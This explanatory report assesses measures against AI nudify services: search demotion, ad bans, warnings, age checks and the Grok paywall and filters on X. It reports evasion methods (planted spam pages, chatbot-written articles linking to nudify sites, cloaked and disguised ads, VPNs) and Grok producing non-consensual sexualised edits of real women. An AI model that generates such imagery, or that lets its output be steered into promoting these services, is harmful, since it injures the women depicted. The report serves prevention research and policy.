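People who search for a nudify tool have usually made up their minds, so the closest comparison is with participants who set out to pirate, as identified by their first query. Among students in this group, all 13 pirated when the results were unchanged, compared with 10 of 14 under mild demotion and 4 of 14 under strong demotion. Among members of the general public who set out to pirate, strong demotion reduced the number who did so from 8 of 12 to 2 of 17. In the first experiment, these would-be pirates made about four searches each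 when pirate links were demoted, against two and a half in the control group. Most still ended up buying the film.

The groups are tiny, but they give a rough idea of scale. If search supplies 25 percent of a nudify site's visits, a 29 percent cut in search visits (the mild version among students who wanted a pirate copy) would reduce its total traffic by about 7 percent. A 71 percent cut (the strong version) would reduce it by about 18 percent. With complete de-indexing, the site would lose 25 percent of its traffic if nobody found another route. Strong demotion would therefore have most of the effect of de-indexing, and mild demotion less than a third. The fall in search visits to the two deepfake sites in May 2024 was closer to the mild version.

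Demotion may work less well on nudify services than on pirated films. Participants who gave up on piracy could buy the same film for about $10 with a gift card from the researchers, but there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a colleague without her consent. The team reports similar results from a third experiment that paid participants only $1.50, so the gift card probably doesn't explain the result. People in a study may also behave better than they do alone, and a single session can't show whether they would have learned to get round the demotion within a month. The research centre takes unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wanted search engines to demote pirate sites, although the researchers say the association had no oversight of the work.

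However, someone who is only curious whether an undressing app works may have less reason to keep looking than someone who wants to watch a film tonight. Demotion could therefore deter these casual visitors more easily than it deterred film pirates.

The strong version in the experiment cleared the first page completely. In November 2025, by contrast, eight or nine of Google's first ten results for two of the three search phrases were nudify tools. Clearing the first page looks more urgent than choosing between demotion and de-indexing, since most of the measured benefit came from clearing it.

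### How promoters get back into the results

Unlike the film researchers, search engines that demote nudify services face opponents who try to restore the old rankings, because some of the services' affiliates specialise in search.

One of their methods is to borrow another site's reputation. Between August and October 2025, Patane found documents on university and government websites that repeated common search terms and had buttons linking to nudify services and AI companion sites. Patane also found chatbot articles from 54 public conversations created between October 2025 and March 2026 on one AI platform. In some, the prompt was for an article on teenage safety or the law, but the finished text still linked to a nudify service. More than 80 percent of the conversations linked to the same profile page, so one person or a small group probably produced most of them.

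List articles also lead searchers to these services. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch foundation that works against online abuse, found that Google's first results for nudify sites were pages that compared and promoted them. Its researchers took the ten sites they tested from the top of those pages, much as a customer would. They removed the search term and the site names from the published report to avoid sending the sites more visitors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found similar articles about Telegram bots. The writers frequently update these articles as Telegram deletes the bots.

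De-indexing a nudify site leaves all of these pages in the results. A search engine can't reasonably de-index a university, so it has to find the planted files one by one. Demoting the university's whole site would also punish the wrong party.

Google can judge one section of a site separately, so that the section no longer benefits from the reputation of the rest, as its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains. Its spam policies also allow it to rank offending sites lower or leave them out of results, and Microsoft reserves a similar right for Bing. These rules apply whatever the spam promotes, so a company that hesitates to judge nudify tools could still remove most of the pages that advertise them. But the spam policies already existed when Patane found the planted documents in Google's results, so the gap is probably in detection.

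When an operator opens a new domain, a demotion that depends on past removals starts from nothing, and a list of de-indexed domains is out of date. Search engines could instead decide what the first page should show for a given phrase, as all three apparently did for the most familiar name in the November 2025 tests. That protection holds no matter how many domains operators register. Promoters can respond by targeting other phrases, but ordinary people type a limited number of phrases, while the supply of domains is practically endless. Search engines also see every query, so they could spot a popular new synonym long before an outside researcher does.

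Pages built around a person's name are harder to catch this way. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women. For 22 members, they found what they call a gateway page, which carries the politician's name with her biography or official portrait and links directly to AI tools. A gateway page may contain no explicit image, so Google's protections for name searches, which look for explicit fakes, would probably miss it.

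The researchers searched only known sites, so their results show what remains in Google's index, including pages that Google may rank too low for most people to see. For 26 members, they found records from domains that had already gone offline, for instance because the authorities had seized them. The content has gone, but a woman's name can still appear in a search result next to a description of pornography until the search engine de-indexes the page. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities seize it.

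### Whether Google and Bing have rules for nudify tools

Google's and Microsoft's published rules on synthetic intimate imagery mostly concern images, not the services that make them. Google's demotion of sites based on removals applies to those that host the images. Its content policies for Search also allow it to demote sites with many violations, but Google must be able to see the violating content on the site. Microsoft says Bing may remove links to intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, but its account of how Bing works doesn't mention nudify tools. Microsoft limits removals to what it calls a narrow set of circumstances, to protect access to information.

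Bing does remove other classes of site. It removes pages that the Internet Watch Foundation and its American and German counterparts have identified as hosting or giving access to child sexual abuse material. In the United States it blocks online pharmacies that the Food and Drug Administration has named in warning letters. In both cases an outside body with expertise draws up the list, so Microsoft does not have to decide which sites are harmful. A regulator could draw up a similar list of nudify services, and search engines could act on it without new technology.

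Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, gives search companies a stronger reason to de-index nudify services because it makes supplying nudification tools an offence. Microsoft says it may remove or demote sites that break local law, so Bing has grounds to de-index these services in Britain. But few of their customers are there. A worldwide effect would need similar laws elsewhere or a decision by the companies to apply one rule everywhere, as Microsoft already does for reported intimate images.

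De-indexing is also easier for outsiders to check. Microsoft says it tries to tell users at the bottom of the page when it has removed results, and it publishes counts of some kinds of removal. Demotion comes with no such notices or counts, and site owners have little claim to an explanation, since Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* does not classify them as recipients of its service.

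Digitalt Ansvar recommends that search engines de-index any site that openly advertises synthetic intimate imagery. Where that isn't technically or legally possible, it recommends sharp demotion, possibly with warnings. The same two measures would suit the tools themselves, with de-indexing for dedicated undressing services and demotion for the general photo editors and face-swap apps that appear in the same list articles. If a search engine misjudges one of these apps, demotion leaves the app some of the traffic from that engine, which de-indexing would cut off entirely.

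## Advertising bans

A nudify site's operator has to apply to advertise, which gives the advertising company several chances to refuse. Search engines list these sites without requiring an application.

To advertise on Google, Facebook or Instagram, a business opens an advertiser account and supplies a way to pay. It then submits the ad, its target audience and the address of the landing page that opens when someone clicks. Software checks the ad against the platform's rules, and human reviewers look at some ads. An approved ad enters an auction each time a space opens on someone's screen. The platform weighs each bid and how well the ad suits that person. In Google's search ads, the winner pays about what the next highest bidder offered, and only if the person clicks.

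If an advertising platform enforces a ban by closing the advertiser's account, rejecting the ad in review or blocking the landing page, nobody reaches the service through the ad. If it takes down an ad that is already running, some people have seen it by then and the platform has usually earned money from it.

### What Google and Meta promised

Since 30 May 2024, Google has enforced a ban on ads that promote making or distributing synthetic content that is sexually explicit or contains nudity (*Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)*, 2024). Google's *Policy update* (2024) applies a similar rule to Shopping ads and also bans ads for tutorials. The stated penalty, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Disallow Services For Deepfake Sexual Content*, is account suspension on detection, without warning, and a permanent ban on advertising with Google.

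Meta already prohibited the promotion of nudify apps when it announced a crackdown in June 2025. *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) describes new software to detect ads for them even when the ads contain no nudity, and matching tools to find copies of ads Meta had removed. Meta also said it was blocking links to nudify sites and had shared more than 3,800 of the sites' addresses with other technology companies since the end of March.

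The same day, Meta announced that it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, a Hong Kong company behind a network of nudify apps. Joy Timeline had kept placing ads even though Meta repeatedly removed them. Indicator, which had tracked the network for over a year, counted dozens of domains, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of ads. The day before the announcement, Indicator still found 13 active ads for one of the company's sites and more than 100 for other nudify services.

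Meta sued to stop Joy Timeline from advertising on its platforms. Even if Meta won completely, Joy Timeline's apps would keep running, so the lawsuit, though severe, could only reduce their reach. When Meta next described the case, nine months later, it reported no outcome.

### What audits found

Indicator tested Google's ban in early August 2024, two months after it took effect. Nine searches related to AI undressing brought up 15 different ads for ten apps or sites. Some of the ten offered many kinds of image and text generation, and one had run hundreds of Google ads, most of them for legitimate uses. Google told 404 Media that it had permanently suspended the advertiser behind the ad it reviewed (*Google Search Includes Paid Promotion of “Nudify” Apps*).

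Google's ban may be holding better now, since search ads brought the ten largest nudify sites almost no visits last winter. But there is no comparable figure from before May 2024, so these sites may never have bought many search ads. Smaller services could also still be buying them.

Meta's ban did not keep nudify ads off its platforms. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 600 identical ads for nudify tools shown to British users between April and July 2025. Matching software should catch identical copies most easily, although some of these ads must have run before Meta announced its tools in June. Indicator found at least 9,156 nudify ads on Meta's platforms between 10 September and early December, bringing its count for 2025 to more than 25,000. It then found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December, pointing to 13 websites and six apps.

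Meta continued to run ads for AI nudifiers in 2026. Indicator's latest count, reported in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), was 11,336 ads between February and early September. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them and took no action on the other 1,616. At least 5,909, just over half, promoted domains or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta.

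Meta reports a much larger number, over 344,000 ads removed in the three months from November 2025 to January 2026, or about 3,700 a day (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Comparing this total with Indicator's few thousand does not establish that Meta catches about 99 percent, because Indicator's counts are minimums and some of the ads Meta removed may have run first, so the two counts could overlap. Meta does not state how many of the 344,000 reached anyone.

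The number of ads is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project identified more than 300 ads on Facebook and Instagram with suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material, most of them for AI image or video apps. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), the ads reached more than 29,000 people, or roughly a hundred per ad. A single successful ad could reach more people than all of them combined. Some nudify ads also promote services that don't work, since Indicator found several that failed to deliver the promised nudes.

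A better measure would be views of nudify ads as a share of all ad views. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) uses a similar measure for scam ads, user reports per million views, because counts of removed content lag behind what scammers do. For nudify ads, it gives only counts of removals, letters and closed accounts.

### How the ads get through

Advertisers mostly disguise one of the things Meta checks. Some make the ad look harmless, as in the videos Indicator describes that have only a few nude frames, which are hard for software trained on sexual images to catch. Others rely on suggestive wording. Indicator reported that an American fashion technology company ran ads inviting users to put a neighbour or a friend's wife in a tiny outfit, and that the landing page had a prominent "Undress" button. A reviewer who saw only the ad would have had to guess what the product did.

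Advertisers also spread their ads over many accounts, so that losing one does little to stop them. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* describes a service that used Facebook pages with AI-generated portraits of ordinary people and bought ads for new addresses that redirected to the real site. Some advertisers use cloaking, showing the platform's review system one page and users another. Meta has sued scam advertisers for cloaking.

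Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report*, published in March 2026, describes the company's work as a contest with opponents who adapt. During 2025, Meta ran six investigations into networks that promoted nudify services and took action against 771 Facebook users and 230 pages. In September 2025, it sent letters to 46 companies demanding that they stop advertising nudify apps. By March 2026, it had shared more than 5,500 addresses with other technology companies. When Indicator presented its latest count in September 2026, Meta again replied that criminals were adapting their tactics.

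Evasion can't be the whole explanation, because an advertiser who keeps using a domain that Indicator has already reported to Meta is doing little to hide. An earlier test by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also points to weak review. Meta promptly removed nude images that the group uploaded to Facebook and Instagram as ordinary posts, but accepted the same images when the group submitted them as ads. The test came before the new tools of June 2025, but it shows that Meta could already recognise the images and was not applying the same check to ads.

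Some of the ads came through GatherOne, one of eleven authorised agencies through which Chinese businesses buy nearly all their Meta ads, because China blocks Facebook and Instagram. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026) used the disclosures that EU law requires on who placed and paid for each ad. It found 43 Facebook pages that named GatherOne and had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that the researchers confirmed could nudify women.

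Meta had removed ads from most of the wider network of 210 pages connected to GatherOne, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one under its child sexual exploitation policy. The Tech Transparency Project also cites a Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, which found that Meta whitelists these agencies' accounts and does not act immediately when its software flags their ads. After the July report, GatherOne said it had stopped accepting new advertiser accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

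Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta has the technology to stop the ads before they run but would lose revenue by doing so. Nudify ads alone must be worth very little to a company of Meta's size, but the agencies brought in $18.35 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its revenue. Meta therefore seems more likely to be reluctant to discipline the agencies than to want to keep these ads.

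Verifying advertisers' identities won't solve this part of the problem, because GatherOne's name was already on the ads. Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 percent, which should make throwaway accounts harder to use.

### What happened when Google banned pharmacy ads

These findings show that Meta did not enforce its ban. An enforced ban might still not reduce the use of nudify services, because people might find them another way. The best evidence on that comes from online pharmacies, whose ads did disappear.

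In February 2010, under pressure from the US Department of Justice, Google stopped showing American users search ads for pharmacies not certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. Bing and Yahoo followed in June. Uncertified pharmacies could still appear in ordinary search results. In August 2011 Google forfeited $500 million in a settlement with the department, and the settlement drew far more press coverage than the ban had.

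Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, followed clicks from the five big search engines between September 2008 and September 2012. Their data came from comScore, which tracks the browsing of about a million American households and scales it up to the whole country. They chose 528 health-related search terms and separated clicks on ads from clicks on ordinary results. Of the banned pharmacies, 25 had a certificate from another body and 135 had none.

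Clicks on pharmacies might have changed without any ban, so the economists needed a comparison. For each banned pharmacy, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of health sites that don't sell drugs, such as medical information pages. They chose the weights so that the mix received about as many ordinary clicks as the pharmacy in the months before the ban. The estimated effect is the difference in ordinary clicks between the two after the ban. To check whether such a difference could easily arise by chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen health sites in place of the pharmacies.

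The simple averages give a good picture of what happened.

| Average monthly clicks per site | Before the ban | After the ban | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified by another body** | | | |
| Ads | 6,531 | 639 | 2 |
| Ordinary results | 1,823 | 5,642 | 4,824 |
| Total | 8,354 | 6,281 | 4,826 |
| **No certificate** | | | |
| Ads | 697 | 52 | 22 |
| Ordinary results | 670 | 880 | 497 |
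| Total | 1,367 | 932 | 519 |

Pharmacies with another certificate lost nearly 5,900 ad clicks a month after the ban but gained about 3,800 clicks from ordinary results, which made up for 65 percent of the loss. Their total clicks fell by 25 percent. After the settlement, ordinary results made up for only 46 percent of the lost ad clicks, and total clicks were 42 percent below their starting point. Pharmacies without a certificate recovered about a third of their lost ad clicks after the ban and none after the settlement. Their total clicks were down 32 percent after the ban and 62 percent after the settlement.

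The table does not adjust for trends that affected all health sites, but the synthetic controls support the main pattern. At the typical pharmacy with another certificate, the gain in ordinary clicks equaled 44 percent of all its clicks before the ban, and 36 percent after the settlement. Pharmacies without a certificate had no statistically significant gain.

Fear may explain much of the difference between the groups. Uncertified pharmacies sold some fake drugs, and after the settlement Americans searched far more often for the bodies that certify pharmacies. The difference remained when the economists compared pharmacies that had received similar numbers of ordinary clicks before the ban, so the lower ranking of uncertified sites doesn't fully explain it. People who searched for cheap or foreign pharmacies, and so already knew what they wanted, were the most likely to switch to ordinary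 results.

The pharmacies' business probably fell less than their clicks did. The data cover only visits from search engines, so a customer who bookmarked a pharmacy after its ads disappeared would be counted as lost. Publicity around the settlement, rather than the ban, also caused some of the fall in clicks after August 2011.

Enforcement took time here too. Google had forbidden ads from uncertified pharmacies before 2010, but some got through. Clicks on the banned pharmacies' ads approached zero only in September 2010, seven months after the new rule. By then Google was using an approved list, and an outside firm, LegitScript, was checking pharmacies against it. A pharmacy that was not on the list could not advertise, even if its ad looked harmless.

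Meta lets AI image apps advertise until it notices that they undress people. An approved list, which apps would have to join before advertising, would burden honest developers of photo editors, who would have to wait for someone to test their product. But it would defeat most disguises, because the tester would look at the app rather than the ad. The list would also need to bind Chinese ad agencies, or the ads would keep arriving through them.

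### What an enforced ban would do to nudify services

An advertising ban would have little direct effect on the largest nudify sites, which get 2.7 percent of their visits from display ads. If 46 to 65 percent of the visitors who come through those ads found another way in, as customers of the better-known pharmacies did, the sites would lose only about 1 to 1.5 percent of their traffic. According to Indicator, the most popular services find customers through adult websites and content creators instead of social media ads, and have many repeat customers.

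Advertising bans could affect small services far more than large ones. One service that 404 Media described in January 2025 had about 240,000 visitors across three domains, and 90 percent of them came from Facebook or Instagram. That share is somewhat misleading, because the operator had set up those domains to receive clicks from ads, and people may have reached the service through other addresses. The three domains had run more than 5,000 ads, so each ad brought roughly 40 visitors. At that rate, the 11,336 ads in Indicator's 2026 count would have brought about half a million visitors, which is very little compared with the largest sites' traffic but a lot for the small services that typically buy these ads.

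These visitors would probably be less likely to find another route than those in the pharmacy case. People searching for a cheap drug still get ordinary search results when the ads are gone, but people scrolling through Instagram weren't looking for a nudify tool and would just see the next post.

Research on ordinary advertising points the same way. Chesnes and colleagues describe a field experiment in which eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, and people clicked the free link to eBay instead. Ads on general search terms brought in new users but made no difference to people who already used eBay. In a Google study of 446 cases where advertisers paused their search ads, ordinary results replaced only 11 percent of the lost clicks. Google sells ads and has an interest in that result, but both studies suggest that ads matter most to businesses that people don't already know.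 The share of traffic that comes from ads understates their importance, because people who discover a service through an ad usually count as direct visitors when they return.

Ads matter particularly for teenagers, because a boy who has never heard of nudify tools can't search for them but can see an Instagram ad that explains what they do. Most of the ads 404 Media examined showed a video a woman had posted on Instagram or TikTok being paused and the frame turned into a nude, which comes close to demonstrating how to do the same to a classmate. In a survey that 404 Media cites, one in ten minors said that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Some advertised apps also had ratings that would not have worried a parent. Indicator found one with over 100,000 downloads that Google's store rated suitable for everyone, and Google deleted it after Indicator got in touch.

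It is hard to tell how often teenagers see these ads, because Meta does not break down its count of removed ads by viewers' age. A few thousand teenage viewers would barely change the traffic figures, but they could include the first person in a school to try such a tool.

The ads can also do harm even if nobody clicks on them. Many of those 404 Media saw showed real women, including well-known influencers, whom the advertiser had digitally undressed without their consent. These ads are themselves synthetic intimate imagery, and Meta was paid to show them to strangers. Rejecting them in review protects the women pictured, even if every potential customer finds the service another way.

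## Warnings, age checks and paywalls

A warning, an age check or a paywall may still deter someone who has found a nudify tool. Some people have so little interest in using it that a small delay is enough to make them give up. Others learn from the obstacle that the act is a crime, or that somebody could trace it to them. A box asking whether the visitor is over 18 only discourages people with little interest, whereas a police notice can also change what people believe about the risk.

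Some nudify customers are wrong about the law. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 4chan users arguing that a fake nude can't be illegal because the naked version of the picture does not exist. In Britain it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. A warning might stop a user who did not know that, but it would probably not stop another user the institute found, who wanted to slip a fake into a woman's group chat because she was already in distress.

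### Warning messages

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues tested warnings in randomised trials. They could not ethically experiment on people looking for child sexual abuse material, so they built fake websites. In one trial, men who clicked through to a site promising "barely legal" pornography either went straight to its entrance or first saw a warning, for instance that the police can trace visitors. In another, the fake site invited men to upload sexual images of women. In both trials, men who saw a warning were less likely to click through.

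Because the warnings were randomly assigned, they very likely caused the difference. But the trials counted only clicks on one page, so they don't show whether a man who turned back gave up or tried another search.

In one test, Twitter showed some users a message when they were about to post a toxic tweet and showed others nothing. The messages generally reduced toxic content, though a small fraction of users became more toxic in response, according to the review of moderation research in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025). The review also covers a study which found that tweets with warning labels often got more engagement, because people came to argue with them. Since public labels can draw attention to a post, this is a reason to show warnings about fake nudes privately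 to the person searching or uploading instead of putting them on the images.

The largest warning scheme with a published evaluation ran on Pornhub. From 22 February 2021, anyone in Britain who typed a search term that the site's owner, Aylo, associated with child sexual abuse material saw a message saying that such material is illegal and pointing them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity. On 11 March 2022, the site added a simple chatbot called reThink to the message, with scripted answers and buttons leading to the helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the scheme until the end of August 2023.

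Their main outcome was searches, measured as the share of Pornhub's British searches that triggered the warning.

| Month | What the user saw | Share of searches that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share fell by a fifth after the chatbot arrived and rose by about 9 percent when it went away, so the chatbot probably helped a little. But the partners had also rewritten the warning in May and June 2023, which makes the last comparison harder to interpret. Scanlan and colleagues found no significant difference between the original warning-only period and the final weeks, when the chatbot was back.

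A bigger problem is that the evaluation had no data from before the first warning, so it can show that searches declined while the warning was up, but not how much the warning itself reduced them. The count also includes only searches that contain Aylo's trigger terms, so a user who learned which words to avoid would look the same as one who stopped searching.

Over a year, Aylo recorded nearly 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, and in almost 82 percent of them the user saw only one. Scanlan and colleagues read this as a sign that most people desist. The evidence is weak, because some of the trigger terms are ambiguous and people who typed one innocently would also see only one warning. Private browsing also splits a person's history into separate sessions. In 5,637 sessions, users kept triggering warnings, with no visible effect on what they typed.

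In about 37 percent of the warned sessions, the user began by typing a trigger term, so these users had probably come for the illegal material. They made 80 percent fewer searches than other warned users but watched about as many videos. Many therefore seem to have settled for the site's legal pornography. Scanlan and colleagues could not tell whether these users later looked for illegal material elsewhere.

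The scheme did much less to get people into treatment. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information (about one for every 1,700 appearances), 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and contacts from 46 identified people. But it supplied around a fifth of the website's new users, which is a lot for a small charity.

Aylo also displays deterrence messages for searches that suggest an interest in intimate images shared without consent. The evaluation doesn't cover these messages, but they show that a company can use the same system against synthetic intimate imagery.

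Britain's National Crime Agency has tried to reach people a step earlier, when they search for a service. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google ads that appeared when people in Britain searched for DDoS-for-hire websites, which customers pay to knock someone else's site or internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Many of the customers are young gamers. The ads explained that such attacks are illegal.

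*Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the campaign by counting attacks, making it one of the few studies of friction to measure the harmful act itself. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

The comparison assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets, which is plausible if they are settling scores with people they play against. It is also one campaign in one country, and something else could have held down British attacks in those months. Even so, it is the most encouraging result for warnings, since people who had merely moved to another DDoS-for-hire site would still have shown up in the count. (Police seizures of the sites themselves raise separate questions.)

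There is a fairly good case for trying the same kind of police ads against nudify services. Many of their customers are probably also young and unsure of the law, and since February 2026 British police have been able to tell them truthfully that making the images is a crime. Police could buy the ads without waiting for a search engine to change its ranking. They would miss people who go straight to a service's site, but they would reach newcomers whichever service they had planned to try.

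### Reddit's opt-in screen

Reddit uses a stronger kind of warning, called a quarantine, for whole communities. Visitors to a quarantined community see a screen about its offensive content and have to choose to continue. Reddit also removes the community from its search results, its recommendations and its page of most popular posts. Existing members can go on posting as before.

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines the quarantine of two communities. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump with over 750,000 subscribers, in June 2019. The researchers compared activity in the six months before and after each quarantine, and used 100 other communities per case to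 allow for trends across Reddit. They measured behaviour from more than 85 million posts and comments, including who posted, how much and in what words.

| Outcome | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users joining | −79.5% | −58% |
| Posting by existing users | −52.4% | +3.8% (not significant) |
| Misogynistic or racist language | Little change | Little change |

The quarantine was effective at keeping newcomers away. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had thought a forbidden label might attract people, but it did not. The effect on existing members is less clear. Posting halved in one community but did not fall in the other, and the members who stayed wrote much as they had before. Later studies of r/The_Donald, summarised by Cima and colleagues, found less activity and toxicity, but more political polarisation and less accurate news. However, those studies also covered further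 restrictions that Reddit imposed after the quarantine.

It is impossible to say how much of the fall in newcomers came from the warning screen. The communities were also hidden from the popular page and search, so most people who would have come across them there never saw the screen. Hiding them probably caused most of the fall, and the screen then deterred some of those who arrived by a link.

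Nudify services should be more vulnerable to a loss of newcomers than a forum is, because they keep fewer of their existing users. Suppose a measure cuts newcomers by 58 percent and does not affect existing users. In the earlier model of monthly users, a forum that keeps 95 percent of its members each month would be only about 15 percent smaller after six months, while a nudify site that keeps 52.5 percent would be 57 percent smaller. A quarantine also affects only one community, whereas a customer who meets an obstacle at one nudify site can switch to another. Reddit's quarantines left the two communities' members with their forums intact, and even its outright bans in 2020 drove only 15.6 percent of the affected users off the platform.

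### Age checks

An age check requires visitors to show an identity document, pass a face scan that estimates age or prove adulthood in some other way. The first American state law requiring pornography sites to do more than ask visitors their age took effect in January 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws by January 2026. In Britain, sites and apps with pornographic content have had to run robust checks since 25 July 2025.

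In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in each American state that had an age-verification law with searches in a synthetic control built from states without one. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were down by about half. Searches for the largest site that ignored the laws were up by nearly half, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) were up by about a quarter.

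These percentages show that some people moved, but not how many. Each is measured from a different baseline, so the rise at the site that ignored the laws could involve far fewer searches than the fall at Pornhub. Search data also leave out people who type an address or use a bookmark.

Pornhub blocked all visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. The drop in searches for Pornhub is therefore closer to the effect of a site withdrawing from a state than to that of an age check. Some users would probably have accepted a check if Pornhub had offered one.

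Visits in Britain followed a similar pattern. After July 2025, Similarweb estimates showed British traffic to Pornhub falling sharply and traffic to some sites without age checks rising, while VPN companies reported a surge in sign-ups. British visitors who use a VPN appear in the data as visitors from elsewhere, so some of the apparent loss at the complying sites is people who are still visiting them.

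*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested the age checks on 154 adult sites and found only one that appeared to detect and block the commercial VPNs the researchers tried. Two more checked every visitor's age regardless of apparent location. The rest tied the check to the visitor's apparent country, which a VPN can change. Governments may be tempted to close this gap by restricting VPNs, and *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that lawmakers in some places are already discussing it. Employees routinely use VPNs to reach their employers' systems, so a ban would burden many people who have nothing to do with pornography.

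The laws aim to protect children, but search and traffic data don't show users' ages, so a 13-year-old who gives up counts the same as a 40-year-old who does. Children may be less likely to pay for a VPN, in which case the checks could work better on them than on users overall, but they may also be quick to find a site that doesn't check. The published figures can't show whether the checks work better or worse on children.

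Nudify services have mostly ignored the British rules. On 1 April 2026, eight months after the rules took effect, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 nudify sites that seemed accessible from the United Kingdom.

| What the site asked for | Sites |
|---|---|
| Proof of age | 2 |
| One click to confirm being 18 or over | 61 |
| Nothing | 100 |

The Telegram bots the institute examined were no stricter. Some had terms requiring users to be adults, but none seemed able to enforce them.

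If a regulator made the ten largest nudify sites check ages, a customer who objected could still use about 150 others. People who want pornography also have many alternatives, and some evidently switch when one site starts checking. Nudify customers have no obvious reason to be more loyal, except that some have unused credits.

A check that covered most nudify sites might have a large effect, though. It would stop many teenagers and probably deter adults too, since few people would want a nudify operator to know who they are. The institute found that the owners of 80 percent of the domains hide their names in the public register, so customers would be giving identity documents to strangers who could blackmail them. In Britain, an age check can't make such a service lawful, because supplying one is an offence whatever the customer's age.

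### The Grok restrictions

Researchers rarely see what goes on inside a nudify site. On X, however, people asked Grok's public account for edits in public replies, often under a woman's own photo, and the account posted the results in the same thread. Outsiders could therefore count both requests and images while X changed the rules.

The surge began on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X to estimate that at least 41 percent of the images in the surge, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the sexualised share at 65 percent, using a wider definition that included men and children.

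| Dates | Who could get edits from Grok's account | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Everyone | 311,762 images |
| 31 December – 8 January | Everyone | Over 4.4 million images |
| 9–13 January | Paying subscribers | Images in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10 percent by 13–14 January |
| From 14 January | Paying subscribers, with a ban on revealing clothing for real people | In February and March, about 3 percent of conversations with an image still sexualised somebody |

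The paywall of 9 January cut the number of images significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, but nobody seems to have published a daily count for the days that followed. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users, who pay for their status, made 22 percent of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. As a rough estimate, if those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78 percent to about 108,000 a day, still three times the daily average before Musk's post.

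A paywall limits who can make requests but has no obvious effect on what they request. X had probably also changed Grok's behaviour, which would explain why the share of images with minimal clothing fell from about half to under a tenth. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026), a CNN report from 14 January, described Grok refusing or toning down requests even from paying subscribers. X announced the ban on revealing clothing the same day, so the new filters seem to have been in place shortly before the announcement.

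Media attention makes it harder to judge a paywall's effect from the number of requests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November and the start of April. Most came between the end of December and 11 January, when media coverage also peaked. Many people presumably joined in because it was in the news, and would have lost interest even without a paywall.

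Fading attention can't explain the change in output as easily. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen sharply by 13 January, when the story was still at its height. Britain's regulator had opened an investigation the day before, and Malaysia and Indonesia had just blocked Grok. The filters probably caused most of the drop. The cause of the later decline in requests is less clear. Requests more than halved between February and March, when X announced no new restriction, so people had either grown bored or learned that Grok usually refused.

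Despite X's new rules, Matthews (2026), a reporter at The Washington Times, found on 15 January that free users could still edit pictures by another route within X. The company said it would also block such images in countries where the law forbids them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

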